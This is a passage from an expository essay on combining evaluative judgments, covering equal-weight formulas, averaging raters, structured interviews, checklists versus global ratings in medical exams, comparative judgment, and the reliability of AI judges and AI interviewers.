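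This correlation corresponds to G in the lens equation. If the ideal weights would reach a validity of 0.50, equal weights would reach 0.44 with uncorrelated criteria and 0.48 with overlapping ones. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" to describe how accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values. A judge therefore probably gains little by deliberating over whether to give leadership a weight of 4 or 5.

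A simple sum can work well even when the true relationship isn't a weighted sum. In the laboratory task with ellipses, people estimated a value that the experimenters calculated by multiplying size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated at 0.97 with that value. Dawes's explanation is that a higher figure on any one feature always meant a higher value, whatever the other two were, and a simple sum approximates such relationships well.

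There is also a reason for equal weights to beat random ones on average. The equal-weight total is what remains after averaging a large number of randomly weighted totals. Averaging preserves what they have in common, which is their relation to the outcome, while their peculiarities cancel out. (Yu and Kuncel's averages for company B seem to contradict this by a hair, but random weights beat equal weights there in only about a third of the runs.)

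Equal weights can also settle arguments. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers told the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman that three qualities mattered: stopping an attacker, limiting serious injury, and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three qualities equally. Dawes reports that the winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure than the one in use, and that the city council accepted it. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

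### When equal weights fail

All of this depends on each criterion being scored in the right direction and on the criteria not being negatively correlated. If the three criteria above had pairwise correlations of −0.4, the equal-weight total would correlate at only 0.57 with the properly weighted one. Most of the variation would cancel out in the sum, and what remained would depend heavily on the exact weights. Graders of chatbot answers could easily run into this problem if they score both thoroughness and brevity.

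Getting a weight's sign wrong can do more harm than any error in its size. Reversing the sign of the least important of the three uncorrelated criteria lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.68. Reversing the most important one lowers it to −0.10, which makes the formula useless. Crude formulas can work if the signs are right. For diagnosing psychosis, equal weights on all 11 questionnaire scores reached only 0.34, and fitted weights reached 0.46. Goldberg reports that adding three of the scores and subtracting two others reached 0.44. Somebody had to find out which five scores to use and which of them to subtract, but that knowledge gained 0.10 over equal weights, and fitting weights to all 11 scores gained only another 0.02.

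Adding a weak criterion can also hurt. Meijer and colleagues warn that equal weights may lower validity when one criterion is strong, the others are weak, and they all correlate considerably. If an employer gives equal weight to an ability test with a validity of 0.50 and a questionnaire with a validity of 0.10, and the two correlate at 0.3, the total has a validity of about 0.37, so the employer would do better to use the test alone. With enough data, fitted weights solve this problem. Dawes puts the minimum at roughly 15 to 20 cases per criterion, while Meijer and colleagues note that equal weights often do nearly as well in samples of up to about 200.

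The last exception is a criterion that acts as a veto, as the ambulance might in the earlier example of chest pain. If one of ten uncorrelated criteria determines the verdict by itself, an equal-weight total correlates at only 0.32 with the right verdict. Giving that criterion a bigger weight helps, and an automatic zero for failing it works better. Both fixes are mechanical rules, so vetoes alone don't justify returning to overall judgment. People also don't seem to be especially good at applying lopsided weights. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, judges did worst (0.51) when each criterion outweighed all the lesser ones combined, and best (0.66) when all the criteria mattered equally.

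### Averaging several raters

A formula makes the combining consistent, but the ratings that go into it are still noisy. The usual cure is to average several raters. Suppose each rating consists of a part that all raters share and an error peculiar to the rater. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the errors by the number of raters. That gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and m is the number of raters:

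reliability of the average = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three has a reliability of 0.67. Five raters reach 0.77 and ten reach 0.87, so the first few added raters help most. Since validity rises with the square root of reliability, going from one rater to three would lift a validity of 0.28 to about 0.36.

In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 clinicians' judgments reached 0.35, better than the typical clinician (0.28) or the typical model of a clinician (0.31). A model fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, leaving the model little to remove, and the model lost some knowledge that the clinicians shared (C was 0.13 for the average, against 0.08 for the typical individual). Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally be more powerful than modelling them, but also far more expensive,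 because every judge must look at every case.

A formula and a panel can improve on a lone judge in three ways. Consistency raises Rs, which in the first worked example took accuracy from 0.38 to 0.54. Better weights raise G, and perfect weights would have added another 0.06. Averaging several people's overall verdicts removes noise, and averaging their ratings of each criterion also raises Re, because less noisy ratings predict the outcome better. A formula can't fully make up for one person's careless ratings of the criteria.

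### What an AI judge would still gain

An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, so there may be less to gain from replacing it with a formula. If a judge like the one in the worked example had an Rs of 0.95 instead of 0.7, its accuracy would be 0.51, and a formula that models it would still reach 0.54. A C of 0.11 would be enough to cancel that advantage.

Whether AI judges are that consistent depends on the task. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays several times each, and one or two scorings were enough for a reliability of 0.80. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports nearly 0.8 for its most reliable model on one test of judging summaries, but 0.56 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions. On MT-Bench, that model gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61% of the time.

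A judge whose scores are mostly consistent can also pick different winners on repeated runs, because a little noise is enough to change the winner when the candidates are close in quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), an AI judge scored eight successive versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed in 69% of cases, but the three runs picked the same best version, or the same set of tied versions, for only 41% of the tables.

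Repeating a request also doesn't capture everything Rs measures. A model could give an essay the same score on every run and still weigh grammar heavily in one essay and barely in the next. To detect this, a researcher would have to collect ratings on each criterion and check how well a single set of weights reproduces the overall scores. If the fit is poor, C would show whether the model's departures from those weights were insight or error. A developer who has measured only agreement between repeated runs doesn't know how much a formula would help.

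Averaging probably offers AI judges less than it offers people. Once reliability is 0.80, removing all the remaining noise can raise validity by at most 12%, for example from 0.50 to 0.56. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made the results more stable but did not bring them to human-level accuracy. Different models help somewhat more, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth has nearly the same form as the Spearman-Brown formula:

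independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten openly available models are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and reports that using different model families or prompt styles does not remove the shared errors. Spearman-Brown treats everything the raters have in common as signal, so a developer who applied it to such a panel would mistake a shared bias for reliability.

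Kohli stresses that the best single model matched or beat the whole panel, scoring 71.8% against the panel's 72.0% on one set of questions and 84.2% against 77.7% on another. The best model is a hard standard, because nobody can tell which judge is best without knowing the right answers, as Goldberg pointed out about clinicians. On the first set, the nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the panel scored more than four points higher than a randomly picked model would on average.

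One large fault of AI judges, scoring too harshly or too leniently, doesn't appear in the lens equation, because the equation uses correlations, which stay the same if a judge takes 200 points off every essay. In Sunkavalli's study, the models' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching to another version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. When the pass mark is fixed, such differences decide who fails. A simple correction based on 30 to 100 essays that people had also scored removed most of the removable error.

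The remaining gain is in the weights, where an AI judge can benefit as much as a human one. If a model consistently gives too much credit for polish, neither repeated runs nor a panel with the same bias will correct it. A formula can, if people set the weights or fit them to expert verdicts. But the flat maximum applies here too, so the benefit should be large mainly where the model gives a criterion the wrong sign or treats a veto as one consideration among many.

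## What does structured interviewing show?

Employers who use structured interviews already divide evaluation into separate steps. They fix the questions and the scoring beforehand, whereas in an unstructured interview the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall judgment. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, count twelve meta-analyses and report that they consistently favoured structured interviews.

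### From job analysis to score

The employer starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and what they need to do it well. In a call centre, for example, they might need patience with angry customers. The employer then writes questions about such qualities and asks every applicant the same ones. Some questions are about what the applicant did in the past, such as how they dealt with an angry client, and others are about what they would do in an imaginary situation.

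Each question has an anchored scale, with written descriptions of what the numbers mean. For the angry client, a 1 might mean that the applicant argued back, a 3 that they stayed calm but left the problem unsolved, and a 5 that they calmed the client and solved it. The interviewer rates each answer separately, and a rule, such as averaging, combines the ratings into one score.

Few interviews include all of this. In 1997 Campion, Palmer and Campion listed 15 components of structure, seven about the interview's content and eight about evaluation. Levashina and colleagues looked for these and three newer components in 104 interviews described in publications from 1997 to 2010.

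| Component | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| **Content** | |
| Questions based on a job analysis | 71% |
| Same questions for every applicant | 74% |
| Limits on prompting and follow-up | 27% |
| Better types of question, such as past behaviour | 78% |
| Longer interview or more questions | 19% |
| Control over other information about the applicant | 17% |
| No questions from the applicant until afterwards | 6% |
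| **Evaluation** | |
| Separate rating for each answer, or several scales | 71% |
| Anchored scales | 66% |
| Detailed notes | 19% |
| Several interviewers | 45% |
| Same interviewers for every applicant | 13% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | 4% |
| Training for interviewers | 52% |
| Statistical rule for combining the ratings | 11% |
| **Newer components** | |
| Limits on small talk | 5% |
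| Recording | 30% |
| Telling applicants what the interview assesses | 5% |

The average interview had about six of the original 15 components. Most of the interviews had separate ratings, but only about one in nine had a statistical rule for combining them. Among the 31 interviews with real applicants, 81% had separate ratings and 19% had a statistical rule.

These shares are probably too low. Levashina and colleagues could count only what each publication described, and they mention one study whose authors claimed 11 components but described only seven. Researchers who average an applicant's ratings may also not report it, because they don't think of it as statistical prediction. Still, an interview can count as structured even if the interviewer makes an overall judgment at the end.

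### How well structured interviews predict

The most prominent recent estimates come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. They estimate that structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42 for job performance, the highest of any selection method they compared, and that unstructured interviews have an average validity of 0.19. An employer choosing between two random applicants by interview score would pick the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one (assuming bell curves, as before).

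The standard figures had been 0.51 and 0.38, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett and colleagues lowered both estimates but widened the gap between them from 0.13 to 0.23.

Validity varies widely around the averages. For structured interviews, it has a standard deviation of 0.19 across settings, so the middle 80% of values run from 0.18 to 0.66. A structured interview near the bottom of that range is no better than an average unstructured one. For unstructured interviews, the same range runs from about zero to 0.39, so a good one can easily outperform a poor structured one.

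A structured interview also predicts better when a formula combines it with other measures than when it is used alone. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining it with five others: an ability test, a biographical questionnaire, an integrity test, a conscientiousness scale and a test of judgment in work situations. The interview got the largest weight, and the combination reached a validity of 0.61. This figure comes from averages of many separate studies and assumes ideal weights, so a real employer should expect somewhat less.

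### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the difference between the old and new estimates comes from a statistical correction. Researchers can usually measure job performance only for people who got the job, and these people's scores tend to vary less than those of all applicants. This range restriction lowers the correlation. If the employer hired on the score itself, the standard correction is:

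corrected r = U·r / √(1 + r²·(U² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation, and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30. If employees' scores vary 90% as much as applicants', the corrected correlation is 0.33. If they vary 70% as much, it is 0.41. A researcher who guesses the ratio wrongly can therefore make a selection method look much better or worse than it is.

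Researchers know the ratio only in some studies. In a predictive study, they score applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, so they can compare the two groups. In a concurrent study, they score current employees and have no applicants to compare them with. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, but earlier reviewers applied the ratio from predictive studies to all of them.

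Sackett and colleagues argue that this badly overcorrects. The employer did not use the score under study to hire its current staff, so hiring should have narrowed the range of that score only a little. In their calculations, the narrowing becomes substantial only when the original hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the new one and the employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants. They think this combination is implausible for the average study. Their "principle of conservative estimation" is to make no correction without a sound basis for estimating how much the range narrowed.

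Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) reply in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that leaving the correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that there was no restriction. A concurrent study can never supply data on applicants, they argue, so requiring such data rules out correction from the start. Two large reviews from the 1980s found similar validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which Oh and colleagues take as a sign of similar restriction. They prefer to estimate applicants' variation from national norms and reduce it somewhat, because Sackett's own 1994 research found that applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than applicants in general.

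Oh and colleagues are right that a correction of zero is also a guess. But similar validities are only indirect evidence of similar range restriction, because applicants may also try harder than current employees and have more reason to fake their answers. Sackett and colleagues seem to have the better case against applying a large correction from a fifth of the studies to the rest. The true average validity of structured interviews could still be above 0.42.

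The correction could also change the 0.23 gap between the two kinds of interview. If employers chose their current staff mostly by overall impression, hiring would have narrowed the range of scores more for unstructured interviews than for structured ones, and a full correction would raise the lower figure more. In 2012, Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt had already argued that both figures needed re-estimating, because nobody had corrected them for both indirect range restriction and journals' tendency to publish stronger results.

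### Why validity varies so much

In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy (2023) argue that researchers have spent too long trying to raise the average and should now try to reduce the spread. They first point out that there are 18,564 ways to choose six components for an interview from 18 possible ones, and that two "structured" interviews may have none in common.

They also have doubts about the questions. An applicant asked about an angry client may describe how they usually perform or how they performed at their best, and typical and best performance are only weakly related. Answering also takes a lot of mental work, since the applicant has to quickly understand the question, search their memory, choose the best example, recall the details and put them into a story. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest breaking such questions into smaller steps, as lawyers do with witnesses.

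Bias toward eloquent candidates is harder to deal with. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine an excellent but reserved tax accountant who loses the job to a livelier, less capable candidate. Anchored scales do not fully prevent this error. A formula doesn't either, because if every rating rewards fluent speech, the average will too.

Sackett and colleagues add that employers build their interviews with varying care and that researchers measure job performance in different ways. A cautious employer might therefore prefer a well-tested biographical questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average validity (0.38) but a better lower bound (0.26, against 0.18 for the structured interview). None of these explanations includes an estimate of how much of the spread it accounts for, and Huffcutt and Murphy say the effects of the separate components are largely unexplored.

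### Structure changes several things at once

The difference between 0.42 and 0.19 can't be attributed only to replacing overall judgment with a formula. An employer who adopts a structured interview usually changes the questions and the scales as well. The employer may also add interviewers, whose averaged ratings are more reliable than one person's. Any of these changes could raise validity.

Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001), in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews*, classified 338 ratings from 47 studies and found that highly structured interviews tend to assess different qualities from those with little structure. Part of the advantage of structured interviews may therefore come from choosing better criteria, which is still a human task.

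An older meta-analysis, in which Michael McDaniel and colleagues pooled 245 correlations covering 86,311 people in 1994, had similar results. According to a course outline for Portland State University's *Personnel Selection*, validity for job performance was 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. Validity varied more with the content of the questions: 0.50 for imaginary work situations, 0.39 for other job-related questions and 0.29 for questions about psychological traits. But an employer who writes out situations in advance has already added structure, so these figures don't cleanly separate the effects of content and structure either.

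Mechanical combination probably explains little of the gap in validity between structured and unstructured interviews. In the equal-weight comparisons described earlier, it raised validity by at most 0.17. If 19% of structured interviews with real applicants used it, it would add only about 0.03 to their average validity. The contribution would be larger if many researchers averaged the ratings without reporting it, but the other components of structure would still account for much of the gap.

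Practitioners also put little emphasis on combining scores when they define structure. Chapman and Zweig (2005), in *Developing a Nomological Network for Interview Structure*, surveyed 592 interviewers and 812 interviewees and found that structure in practice has four dimensions. The Canadian Psychological Association's *Hire Better Job Applicants Using a Structured Job Interview* lists four defining characteristics, none of which is a rule for combining scores: questions based on the job, the same questions for everyone, a standard scoring key for each answer, and little small talk.

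Ganzach and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the combining step. Within one set of structured interviews, a formula beat the interviewers' global judgments, and using both together did best.

### Delaying the overall judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in the Israeli army in 1956. He had noticed that interviewers' overall ratings poorly predicted how recruits would later perform. As he recounts in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019), he had interviewers score six traits separately instead: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive evaluation from an unstructured interview. Combining the scores with an intuitive prediction that interviewers made after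 scoring the traits worked best.

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that intuition becomes much more accurate when interviewers delay it until the end of a structured process. The army's results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the interviewers who delayed their intuitive judgment had also asked different questions and learned different things about the recruits. Better information might have improved their intuition just as much without the delay.

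Delaying the overall judgment should help because people form impressions quickly, revise them slowly and then ask questions that tend to confirm them, so an early verdict can influence every rating that follows. But Kahneman and colleagues describe no experiment that changed only the timing. A direct test would give all interviewers the same questions and scales, then randomly assign half to make their overall judgment before the separate ratings and half to make it afterwards.

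The three authors apply the idea to business decisions in their Mediating Assessments Protocol. In a Washington Post interview that the *NZ Herald* carried, Kahneman described holding back intuition as one of its main aims. A company that is thinking of buying a competitor would follow these steps:

1. The team investigating the deal chooses a handful of criteria in advance, such as likely cost savings and the quality of the competitor's managers.
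2. It rates the deal on each one, using only the facts relevant to that criterion and ignoring how much the criterion matters overall.
3. The board goes through the ratings one at a time and accepts or changes them. Members avoid general comments about the deal unless they discover something that rules it out, such as accounting fraud.
4. The board looks at all the ratings together, discusses the deal as a whole and votes.

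For decisions that come up often, Kahneman and colleagues recommend rating each case by comparing it with past ones. An investor would ask whether a new company's founder ranks among the best founders the firm has met or in the second quartile, which is clearer than calling the founder "strong".

The protocol has people combine the ratings themselves. Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the criteria explicit weights, because executives reject methods that make decisions mechanical and because the criteria may interact. The first reason is about acceptance rather than accuracy. The second is stronger, but a simple sum often works well even when criteria interact, and a mechanical rule can include a veto. A board could also record its overall judgment as one more rating and average it with the rest, as the army did.

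There is little evidence that the protocol improves business decisions. Kahneman and colleagues describe one venture capital firm that adopted its main features. Members of the firm said that it saved time and had led to several distinctly better investments, but investors are poor judges of their own recent decisions. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that "quantitative effects will take years to assess." A company may attempt a merger only once or twice a decade, so there may never be enough cases to measure the protocol's effect on mergers.

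### When an AI holds the interview

In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) varied who conducted job interviews but left the hiring decision to people. Of 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, a recruitment firm randomly assigned the eligible ones to a human recruiter, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one kind of interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

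Both kinds of interviewer followed the same structured guide, with required questions and room for follow-ups. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test, scored them and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed had expected the AI's interviews to be lower in quality.

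Most of the increase in starts came from the extra offers. But among those who accepted an offer, the shares who started and who stayed were both about 6% higher in the AI group. If the recruiters had only become more lenient, both shares should have been lower, because the additional recruits should have been worse than usual. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired were no less productive.

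Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to consistency. The AI's interviews were more uniform than the recruiters' while still responding to each applicant, and they drew out more of the information that recruiters use. But only slightly more of the AI's interviews covered enough of the required topics and had a natural opening and closing (42%, compared with 39% of the human ones).

Separating the interviewer from the evaluator may also have contributed. Recruiters in the human group evaluated only interviews they had held themselves, whereas in the AI group they evaluated interviews they had taken no part in. A recruiter who has just spent time with an applicant may already have formed an impression, so the separation could help even with a human interviewer. The experiment had no group in which one recruiter held the interview and another evaluated it, so its results cannot distinguish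 between these explanations.

The AI had practical drawbacks too. Technical problems affected 7% of its interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian thinks the current technology is best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. He took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

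The recruiters' decisions also show that people making overall judgments can change how they weight the evidence. They gave higher scores to AI-led interviews, mostly by moving applicants from low to medium, but then relied less on those scores and more on the language test. This may have been sensible if the AI's interviews made applicants harder to tell apart. A formula could also use different weights for the two kinds of interview, but someone would have to choose them openly and could check them against results. The firm already has the scores, decisions and employment records for such a check, though only for the people it hired.

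## When do experts' overall ratings measure better than checklists?

Splitting an evaluation into separate ratings can also make it worse. The strongest evidence comes from practical exams for doctors, in which an examiner watches someone work and measures how skilled they are. In most of the earlier studies, the experts were predicting a distant outcome instead.

Many of these exams follow a format called the objective structured clinical examination. Candidates move through timed stations and perform a different task at each, such as closing a wound or interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Some examiners use a checklist to mark which specific actions the candidate performs. Others use a global rating scale to grade the quality of the whole performance or of a few broad aspects of it.

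### Checklists in surgery and psychiatry

In a 1998 study by Regehr and colleagues, 53 surgery residents (doctors with one to six years of surgical training) performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist for that operation and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

The global ratings were more consistent from station to station than the checklist scores. Their reliability was 0.89 when the raters were surgeons who had first completed a checklist and 0.85 when they were surgeons who hadn't, compared with 0.79 for the checklists. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an exam scored by checklist would need about 17 stations instead of eight to reach 0.89.

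Global ratings also tracked experience better. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. Completing a checklist first did not make the global ratings more valid. Examiners may give a resident a higher rating because they can tell the resident is senior, which would inflate the relation between ratings and training. But Regehr and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of how the operations turned out.

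In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues extended the criticism to psychiatric interviews. Many medical educators came to accept the title's claim as a general rule, but the evidence for it came mainly from two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh later tested it at 27 stations with residents in their first four years of internal medicine. They found only one station where global ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not, and 13 where both rose equally.

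### Most global ratings are itemized too

The broadest comparison is by Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*. They found 45 studies, covering 1,819 trainees, that used both methods to measure the same skill in simulated medical tasks.

| | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
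| Reliability between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency between items on the scale | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Average number of items | 19 | 6 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well on both. Global scales were more reliable between stations, but nearly all the studies with several stations used one global scale throughout and a new checklist for each task. Part of the difference may therefore come from examiners' familiarity with the scale. The very high consistency between items on the global scales is also ambiguous, because a halo effect would produce it too. (Only a handful of studies reported that figure.)

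Ilgen and colleagues found that checklists and global scales were similar most of the time at distinguishing trainees at different levels. Where one was better, it was usually the global scale. However, the same examiner completed both in 39 of the 45 studies, so the first score could easily have influenced the second.

The last row of the table matters most for deciding whether to divide an evaluation. A typical "global" scale has about six items, and in more than half of the studies that described their scales, written descriptions of observable behaviour explained the grades. Such scales closely resemble the anchored scales of a structured interview. These studies mostly compare a few broad, graded criteria with many narrow, yes-or-no ones, so they are weak evidence for giving up separate criteria altogether.

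*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* allows a more direct comparison because it included a checklist, a scale of nine broad competencies, and a single overall rating. Across 144 assessments, the overall rating correlated at 0.85 with the competency scale but only 0.19 with the checklist. Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated about equally with the overall rating (0.27) and the competency scale (0.24), and less with the checklist (0.14). The checklist's lower correlation with the test could be due to chance in a group of this size, but the checklist also had poor reliability.

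Narrow checklist items can work if examiners score each one on a scale. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on ultrasound examinations of the heart, using a checklist with a five-point scale for each item. The checklist and the global rating both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. A yes-or-no item gives the same credit to a barely adequate image and an excellent one, so some of the weakness of ordinary checklists probably comes from discarding information the examiner had.

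### Why a checklist can reward thoroughness over skill

Suppose a station has a patient with headaches and a checklist of 20 questions. An experienced doctor suspects migraine after the third answer, asks five more questions to rule out anything dangerous, and spends the remaining time explaining the treatment, for a score of 8. A student who has memorized the list scores 18 by asking 18 questions, but has no idea what the answers mean.

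Ilgen and colleagues write that checklists may reward thoroughness at the expense of actions that better reflect competence. Part of the problem is that checklists add up points for separate items, while the value of a question in a diagnosis depends on the answers so far. Once the doctor has enough information, another question may only waste the patient's time. Checklist designers could give full credit for a shorter route to the right diagnosis, but they would have to anticipate every sensible route.

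*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* also notes that the checklist items a candidate misses often don't reveal whether the problem was knowledge, skill or reasoning. To find out what existing measures were missing, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, filmed 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians interviewing simulated patients. They believed exam designers first need to know how experts' interviewing differs from novices'. If experts differ in the order or timing of their questions, a count of the questions they asked can't detect it.

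### Comparative judgment

Some exam boards and researchers go further and drop criteria from the scoring. In comparative judgment, an assessor reads two essays and says only which is better. Other assessors compare each of those essays with others, and a statistical model turns all the choices into a score for each essay. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* explains that harsh and lenient assessors are no longer a problem because nobody awards a mark.

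The usual model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives each essay a quality score and assumes that the chance of one essay beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of essays A and B. If the scores are equal, each essay wins half the time. If a is one point higher, A wins about 73% of the time. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits the assessors' choices. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. Each result gives odds of 3 to 1. The model multiplies these to get odds of 9 to 1, a 90% chance that A beats C, even if no assessor has compared A with C.

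Researchers commonly measure the reliability of these scores in one of two ways, according to Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. One is to divide the assessors into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices, and see how well the scales agree. The other, scale separation reliability, needs only one scale:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

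If the essays' scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.8, the reliability is 0.8.

Reliable scores take many comparisons. Across 49 assessments, a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two pieces, an exam board with 100 essays would need about 500 to 700 judgments to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. Reliability was also more likely to level off as comparisons were added when the assessors were experts or fellow students than when they were novices.

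Comparative judgment has its own weaknesses. The scores are relative, so someone must still decide where the pass mark falls. Students also learn little from their scores about what to improve. And the scores reflect the assessors' consensus, including any bias they share.

### Does adaptive pairing inflate reliability?

Some platforms use earlier results to choose each pair, usually matching essays that seem similar in quality. Comparing essays of similar quality is more informative than comparing essays of very different quality, so this adaptive pairing should need fewer judgments, but it also made comparative judgment look more reliable than it was.

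Bramley showed by simulation in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability above 0.8 even from random data. If assessors chose between essays by tossing a coin, some essays would win every time in the first few rounds. Adaptive pairing would then mostly match them with other lucky winners. They would seldom meet the unlucky losers again, so few later results would correct the false gap between the two groups, and the formula would treat the wide spread of scores as real differences in quality.

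Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, studied real English essays from the GCSE, an exam that most British pupils take at 16. The reported reliability with adaptive pairing was 0.97. To check it, they had assessors compare every essay in a subset with every other one, and the corrected figure was 0.84. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with other information about the pupils. The higher reliability, even after correction, evidently did not make the scores more valid.

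The criticism changed practice. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the developers of the original software modified their algorithm in response. The criticism undermines early claims that comparative judgment was far more reliable than marking by criteria, but it doesn't discredit the method when pairing is ordinary rather than adaptive.

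### Two separate choices

In comparative judgment, assessors decide which essay is better overall without having to say why, and a formula combines their decisions. An organization can therefore choose separately whether assessors should rate individual criteria and whether a formula should combine their judgments.

| | A formula combines the judges' verdicts | The judges discuss and decide |
|---|---|---|
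| **Each judge rates separate criteria** | Structured interview with averaged ratings | Kahneman's protocol for company boards |
| **Each judge gives an overall verdict** | Comparative judgment of essays | Panel interview with no scoring rule |

Averaging the overall judgments of Goldberg's clinicians also belongs in the lower left cell, and it worked better than modelling the clinicians. An exam board that distrusts checklists can therefore keep much of the benefit of a formula by using one to combine its examiners' overall ratings.

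### Scientific talks and grant proposals

In the 1990s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, had to choose between overall and itemized ratings of grant applications. A committee report, NIH (1996), used research on measurement and decision-making to examine how reviewers score applications, though it started from the premise that the existing system worked reasonably well. Judgment psychologist Hal Arkes later complained in *The Nonuse of Psychological Research at Two Federal Agencies* that the NIH and the National Science Foundation had declined to follow or even test suggestions from that research.

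The NIH's stated reason for refusing separate ratings was that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) compared them at scientific conventions in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Some participants gave each talk a single overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Reliability between raters was higher with separate criteria in four of the six sessions. The difference was significant in three of those four, and across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, separate criteria again gave higher reliability, but the difference was not significant.

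Arkes and colleagues add that separate ratings varied less in 35 of 43 sessions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging several ratings reduces their spread anyway. If five ratings have equal variances and correlate at 0.5, their average has 60% of the variance of a single rating. The reliability results are better evidence, but they show only that raters agreed more. Unlike the surgery study, the experiments had no independent measure of quality for checking whether the raters were right.

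Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, ran experiments with colleges and job applicants instead of scientific work. People rated colleges, each described by four characteristics, both overall and one characteristic at a time. The sum of the separate ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, which is nearly inevitable because the sum is made up of ratings of those same characteristics.

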